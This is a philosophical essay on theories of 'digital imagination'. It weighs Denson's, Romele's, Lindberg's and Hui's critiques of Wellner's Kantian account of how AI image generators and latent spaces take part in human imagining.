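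People will be tempted to let software rank their options when they have too many. A designer could have a program sort the million views and look only at the first ten. The designer would still choose among the ten and decide what they meant, but would not know what the ranking had left out, like the woman who never saw the lumber advertisement.

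## Do the objections to digital imagination succeed?

In *Artificial Imagination*, the media theorist Shane Denson (2024) agrees with Wellner that imagination has a history, that technologies take part in it, and that digital media have changed it. But he objects to the idea of layers, and to her claims about what people gain and keep when AI does some of their imagining.

### Three things called a layer

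In design software, users can see a layer and switch it on or off. Neural networks also have layers, but these consist of artificial neurons, which people using an image generator don't see or switch on and off. Denson concludes that Wellner has turned a feature of certain interfaces into a metaphor, and that it is unclear how the metaphor applies to AI.

The arithmetic inside a network supports him. Each layer receives a list of numbers, h, from the layer before it and computes a new list:

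new h = f(W · h + b)

Training sets the weights W and the offsets b, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer works well only on lists like those it received in training. A user therefore can't remove a layer from the middle of a network the way they might hide the water pipes in a kitchen plan.

Wellner also uses the word in another way, counting each round of Deep Dream as a layer. That makes three senses:

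| Sense of "layer" | Example | Can the user see it? | Can the user remove it and keep the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface overlay | The pipes in a kitchen plan | Yes | Yes |
| Network layer | One stage of neurons in an image generator | Not in ordinary use | No |
| Round of processing | One pass of Deep Dream | Yes, as an intermediate picture | No, because later rounds build on it |

Wellner's best reply, in a sentence Denson quotes from the 2021 article, is that digital technologies, including neural networks, "provide contents for the layers or suggest links between them". On this reading, the network fills the layers of imagination, and its own layers are irrelevant. In Photoshop, an example Wellner doesn't use, generative fill puts each AI-made addition on a separate layer, which the user can hide or delete.

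This reply works for AI inside layered software, but much less well for a text-to-image program that returns one flat picture, which has no layers to fill. Wellner also makes the reply harder to use by counting rounds of Deep Dream as layers, because those layers do belong to the program's own processing.

Wellner could answer the complaint about visibility separately. If a layer is a set of information, it doesn't have to be visible. Deep Dream also lets people see network layers indirectly. Amplifying an early layer fills the picture with strokes and simple patterns, and amplifying a later one produces eyes and animals. But Wellner's texts contain no good answer to the complaint that network layers can't be freely recombined, and digital imagination is supposed to consist in recombining layers.

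Denson also suspects that "layering" may have come to mean the division of labour itself, with human meaning placed above an automated imagination. Wellner's reply to the referees, published three years before his critique, gives him some support, because in it Wellner models a person's subjectivity as layers and says that AI can perform some of them. A "layer" can therefore be a set of pipes on a plan or a part of somebody's self, and a claim that is true of layers in the first sense may not hold in the second.

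### Does AI free people from schematizing?

Wellner claims in the 2021 article that AI relieves people of the need to focus on "schematization", so they can concentrate on inventing new schemes or concepts. Denson asks when people ever had to focus on it. In Kant's theory, applying schemas is a condition of experiencing any object, and it happens automatically. Someone who sees a dog hasn't had to focus on schematizing it, so a machine can't relieve them of that task.

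On the most charitable reading, Wellner uses "schematization" to mean deliberately working out examples. Suppose a furniture designer usually sketches forty chairs before settling on one. If software produces the forty, the designer has more time to think about a new kind of seat. This does save the designer drawing, but they still need their own schema of a chair to see that the forty pictures show chairs.

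Wellner could also draw on Stiegler's argument that the images people store outside the mind affect how they imagine. After looking at forty generated chairs, the designer may have different expectations of what a chair looks like. This supports co-shaping but not the claim about relief, because the software then influences the designer's schematizing instead of taking it over. Denson's objection succeeds here, and none of Wellner's texts answers it.

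He draws a less optimistic lesson from the comparison with Kant. A schema makes perception possible partly by fitting things to a type, which he calls a kind of stereotyping. An AI model does something similar with statistical correlations, which helps to explain algorithmic bias. If machines did more of this work, their stereotypes would be added to our own.

### Can human meaning stay as it was?

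Denson's objection about meaning uses Wellner's main premise against one of her conclusions. If human capacities change with technology, it would be strange for the capacity to produce meaning to be the exception.

Denson argues that "meaning" depends on imagination whether it is conceptual or aesthetic. It might be conceptual, as when someone takes a picture to be of a dog, and imagination is what connects concepts with what people sense. Or it might be aesthetic, as when someone finds the picture beautiful, and Kant explains beauty by the free play of imagination and understanding. So Denson can't see how automating imagination would leave meaning unaffected.

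Wellner has a partial reply, having left the production of meaning to people without claiming that meaning never changes. Someone who has seen a hundred AI-generated film posters may expect the next thriller's poster to look a certain way and still decide what it suggests. So people can still produce meaning even while software changes the meanings they produce. Wellner doesn't draw this distinction in the 2021 article, however, and Wellner's optimism there about the division of labour depends on not examining it closely.

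In the 2024 chapter, Wellner uses the idea of relegation to give humans less control over meaning. She doesn't cite Denson there, so the chapter isn't a reply to him, but she concedes much of what he asks for. His critique deals only with the article on Ihde and Stiegler. It is strong against the picture of people calmly interpreting what machines supply, but much weaker against Wellner's work as a whole.

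### Latent space as a schema

Denson wants to keep the idea that imagination now lies partly outside the mind, and he looks for a better account of the outside part. He starts from the writer Ian Bogost's remark about text-to-image programs: "These aren't images; they're imagination." Bogost meant that people use such programs mostly to visualise an idea, and only occasionally because they need a picture.

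For the outside part, Denson proposes a model's latent space, its compressed internal representation of the data it has learned from. The first version of Stable Diffusion, for example, handles a picture of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers as a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times smaller. In a simple image generator, the trained network g turns a position z in the latent space into a picture x:

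x = g(z)

Different values of z give different pictures, including some that were not in the training data. Denson compares the latent space to Kant's schema for "dog", arguing that, like the schema, it is not itself an image and has no point of view of its own.

The point of view matters because of an argument Denson takes from the philosopher Alan Thomas. People see a red apple as white inside, although only its skin is visible. Thomas attributes this to productive imagination, which fills in what the senses leave out. He adds Jean-Paul Sartre's observation that people imagine an object from several sides at once. Thomas suggests that to see an apple as viewed from a particular place, a person needs an idea of the apple that isn't tied to any one viewpoint. Productive imagination supplies that idea and so gives perception its perspective.

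If imagination provides the point of view in all perception, then having a point of view can't distinguish modern imagination from digital imagination, which is a problem for Wellner's history. Wellner can reply that the modern phase was a search for new points of view, as with the telescope and the cinema, and that people can stop searching and still have a point of view. I think that reply is sound, though it makes the change from modern to digital imagination smaller.

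Denson describes the change differently, drawing on the media theorist Alexander Galloway. In photography, the lens sits at the tip of a cone that opens out onto the world. In computational images, the cone is reversed, with the object at the tip and possible viewpoints around it. Design software stores a kitchen from all sides, even while the user looks at it from the front. A self-driving car combines data from cameras and laser sensors into a model of the street that people rarely see. Denson considers switching layers on and off a minor feature of such systems. It matters more to him that an invisible model determines which views can appear.

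His account covers cases that Wellner's handles badly, especially the self-driving car and the flat picture from a text-to-image program. But it conflates having no single viewpoint with being general. A stored model of one kitchen has no single viewpoint, yet it represents only that kitchen, whereas Kant's schema for "dog" covers all dogs. An image generator is general, but it learned from pictures that were mostly taken from one position each. Even the compressed grid in Stable Diffusion keeps the layout of a particular picture, so a dog seen from the left in the picture is still seen from the left in the grid. The trained rule g, taken together with the whole range of latent-space positions that yield dogs, does lack a viewpoint. This combination is closer to Kant's schema, which he called a rule, than a latent space alone would be.

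Denson also holds that these artificial schemas limit what can be pictured. This is plausible for a given model's output, which can favour types that were common in its training data. It is harder to show for the model's users, who can reject the picture or draw another. He replies in effect that everyone now lives among such images and machine-made maps, whether or not they use a generator. But his evidence is a comparison between theories, and he doesn't measure how far people's own imagining narrows.

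Denson's and Wellner's accounts are more compatible than Denson allows. Denson explains how a system produces pictures and why some are more likely than others, while Wellner describes what people do when they combine the results. Denson also holds that crediting an AI model with imagination "is not to pay [it] a compliment" and doesn't imply that it has any subjectivity.

### Whose imagining is it?

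If imagination lies partly in a machine, one may ask whether anybody experiences that part. Commenting on Wellner's article, Liberati described digital imagination as a change to an essential element of phenomenology. Phenomenologists have reason to consider the change large, because they study imagining as people experience it, and nobody experiences a network's calculations.

In replying to the referees, Wellner draws on Husserl's notion of fantasy as a "quasi perception". Someone who imagines a centaur has an experience as if they were seeing one, and doesn't inspect a picture in the head. The same holds for imagining a tune. Wellner combines this with the views of Ihde and Stiegler to arrive at the layered self, in which AI can perform some of the layers.

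Husserl's account helps with one of Denson's complaints, because it allows a layer to contribute to imagining without being visual. It helps less with externalisation. A quasi-perception is still somebody's experience, and so far as anyone knows, a network that generates a centaur has no experience as if of seeing one. Wellner can say that the network contributes to a person's experience, much as a phonograph record contributes to hearing. This preserves the idea of a shared imagination, but it means that the network contributes to imagining without itself imagining.

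Romele (2017), in *Imaginative Machines*, attributes more imagination to machines. He follows the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, for whom productive imagination works outside the mind, in language and especially in stories, where a plot joins scattered events into a whole. Romele argues that software does something similar when an algorithm puts a database in order. The database corresponds to Kant's sensibility, which receives material, and the algorithm to the understanding, which organises it. Facebook's Year in Review, for example, selects a user's photographs and arranges them as the story of a year. Romele concedes that the feature looks mechanical after a few viewings.

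Romele disagrees with Wellner about memory, meaning and what software can do alone. Wellner has the better case on memory, since a database stores records and Romele's own comparison depends on one. Romele also attributes productive imagination to certain machines as an "intrinsic capacity", while Wellner places it in what people and machines do together. But elsewhere Romele limits the comparison between software and imagination to an analogy, which is not enough to establish an intrinsic capacity.

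The disagreement about meaning goes deeper. According to Romele, digital imagination lagged behind human imagination on the early web, nearly caught up with it on social media, and overtakes it with big data. Data analysis finds connections between people and events that look unrelated to a human observer, and it is supposed to give people's lives a meaning that they can't perceive themselves. This is close to relegation, and far from Wellner's 2021 view that meaning is left to people. But a correlation between two habits has no meaning until someone takes it as a reason to do something, such as offer or refuse a loan.

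Lindberg (2025), in *AI*, gives a reason for denying that generative AI itself imagines. She grants that AI works with likeness and difference, as imagination does, and can produce new patterns from old ones. But she argues that it lacks Kant's reflective judgement, the ability to find coherence in something when no concept is given in advance. Her example is *Sunspring* (2016), a short film that Oscar Sharp made from an AI-written script. The result is absurd, but the program did not recognise this. Instead, the artist judges what is worth showing, and the public then makes its own judgement.

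An absurd script from 2016 is weak evidence about AI now, and much better scripts wouldn't settle the matter either. Lindberg mentions a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery in which 1,634 people rated AI-generated poems more favourably than poems by well-known poets. The readers did the judging, so the result shows that AI can produce poems people like, but not that it can tell which ones are good. A program that ranks its own drafts is closer to a counterexample. Lindberg would then have to explain what reflective judgement adds to a reliable ranking, and she could give Kant's answer, that it adds a pleasure somebody feels.

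Lindberg therefore disagrees with Wellner narrowly but clearly. Wellner holds that algorithms "apparently" follow Kant's account of imagination, while Lindberg thinks they reproduce the schematizing part of that account but lack the judging part.

In *Imagination and the Infinite* (2023), the philosopher Yuk Hui treats the contrast between determined machines and free human beings as a new version of Kant's third antinomy. An antinomy is a pair of opposed claims that each seem provable. In this case, the claims are that some events begin in freedom and that everything happens according to laws of nature. Kant thought both could be true, with laws governing the world as it appears to people and freedom belonging to things as they are in themselves.

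Hui suggests that imagination is "always already artificial", and that philosophers would do better to develop an organology of it. The term comes from Stiegler, whose organology studies how human organs, technical organs and social organisations evolve together, as Lemmens and Van Den Eede explain. This is very close to co-shaping, but it conflicts with Wellner's older name for the theory, "posthuman imagination", which implies that imagination was once purely human. If Hui is right, it never was, and Wellner's own use of Stiegler also suggests this. "Digital imagination" is therefore the safer name, because it refers to a recent form of something that has always involved tools.

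Wellner and Hui ask different questions about freedom. Wellner asks who directs a particular activity, such as a drive with a navigation app, and the answer can change from moment to moment. Hui asks how an account of imagination can include both a free being and a determined machine. Surprising pictures don't help answer Hui's question, because an image generator can surprise its user and still be fully determined. With the same weights, prompt, settings and random starting numbers, it will normally produce the same picture.
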